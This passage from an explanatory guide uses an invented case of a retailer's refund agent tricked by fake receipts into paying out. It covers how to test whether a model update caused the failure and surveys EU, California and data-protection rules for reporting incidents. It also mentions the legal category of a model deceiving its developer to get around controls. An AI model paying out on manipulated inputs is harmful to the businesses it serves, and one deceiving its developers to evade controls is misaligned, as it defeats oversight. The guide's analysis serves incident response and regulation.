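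The third case needs an experiment, because an update shortly before an incident may be a coincidence. The retailer could run 20 of the fake receipts ten times each on both the old and new models, with a dummy payment function and everything else unchanged. If the old model paid six of its 200 requests and the new model paid 150, the update would clearly be a cause. If both paid about 150, the agent had probably been vulnerable all along and nobody had tried the trick before. The retailer can run this test only if the platform still offers the old model.

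Even a clear result wouldn't make the model developer solely responsible, because the platform provider should have passed on any warning and the retailer should have tested the new version.

The retailer should then add the fake receipt to its regular tests and correct the authorization record. An invented entry might read:

> **Version 1.1** Automatic refunds stop at €8,000 a day or 20 an hour, whichever comes first. Only the head of customer service may restart them. The reason for this change is the lamp refunds of 9 June.

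It should keep version 1.0 as well, because that version shows which rules applied on the night.

### Who has to report an incident

The main AI laws on incident reporting cover much more serious events than the lamp refunds.

| Rules | Who reports, and to whom | What they must report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, to a national authority | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
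| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Developer of a model with systemic risk, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Similar harms that involve the model; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for cybersecurity breaches |
| California's frontier-model law | Frontier developer, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger |

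Article 73 makes the provider responsible for the report. If the invented hiring agent turned out to reject applicants because of their ethnic origin, the platform company that sold it would have to notify the authority. The retailer, as deployer, would have to tell the platform company first and then the authority. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), the Commission also drafted a reporting template and expected its guidance to apply from 2 August 2026.

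The 2026 amendment postponed the main high-risk duties to 2027 and 2028, which makes it less clear what that date means. Even if Article 73 kept its original date, it applies only to high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect until those duties begin.

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the voluntary code of practice adds deadlines. Ezell and colleagues note that a draft of the code asked for the chain of events and a root cause analysis, but that the EU had not explained how to do the analysis. A developer may also need logs from the platform provider and deployer to reconstruct the chain of events, and neither of them has to report under these rules.

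The Commission has begun to use its powers. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) dates the first test to October. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face was reportable, but that future incidents may not be.

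California's threshold is higher still. Besides incidents that cause death or injury, its law covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from one incident. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. This last category is unusual because it doesn't require anyone to have been harmed.

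Most failures of ordinary business agents therefore fall outside all three sets of rules. The lamp refunds do, because the agent isn't high-risk and the only loss is money. Judging by the public facts, the PocketOS deletion probably does too. Most near misses also fall outside them, although aviation investigators learn a lot from near misses. If the retailer had caught the fake receipts after three refunds, the information would have been just as useful to other shops.

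Data protection law is more likely to apply. In the EU, a company must report accidental loss or disclosure of personal data to the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A supplier that processes the data on the company's behalf must tell the company without undue delay. If the refund agent had shown customers each other's orders, the retailer would have had 72 hours to report it. Because the agent only gave away money, no AI incident law requires the retailer to warn other shops on the same platform about the fake receipt, though the platform provider could warn them all in an afternoon if the retailer sent it the log.
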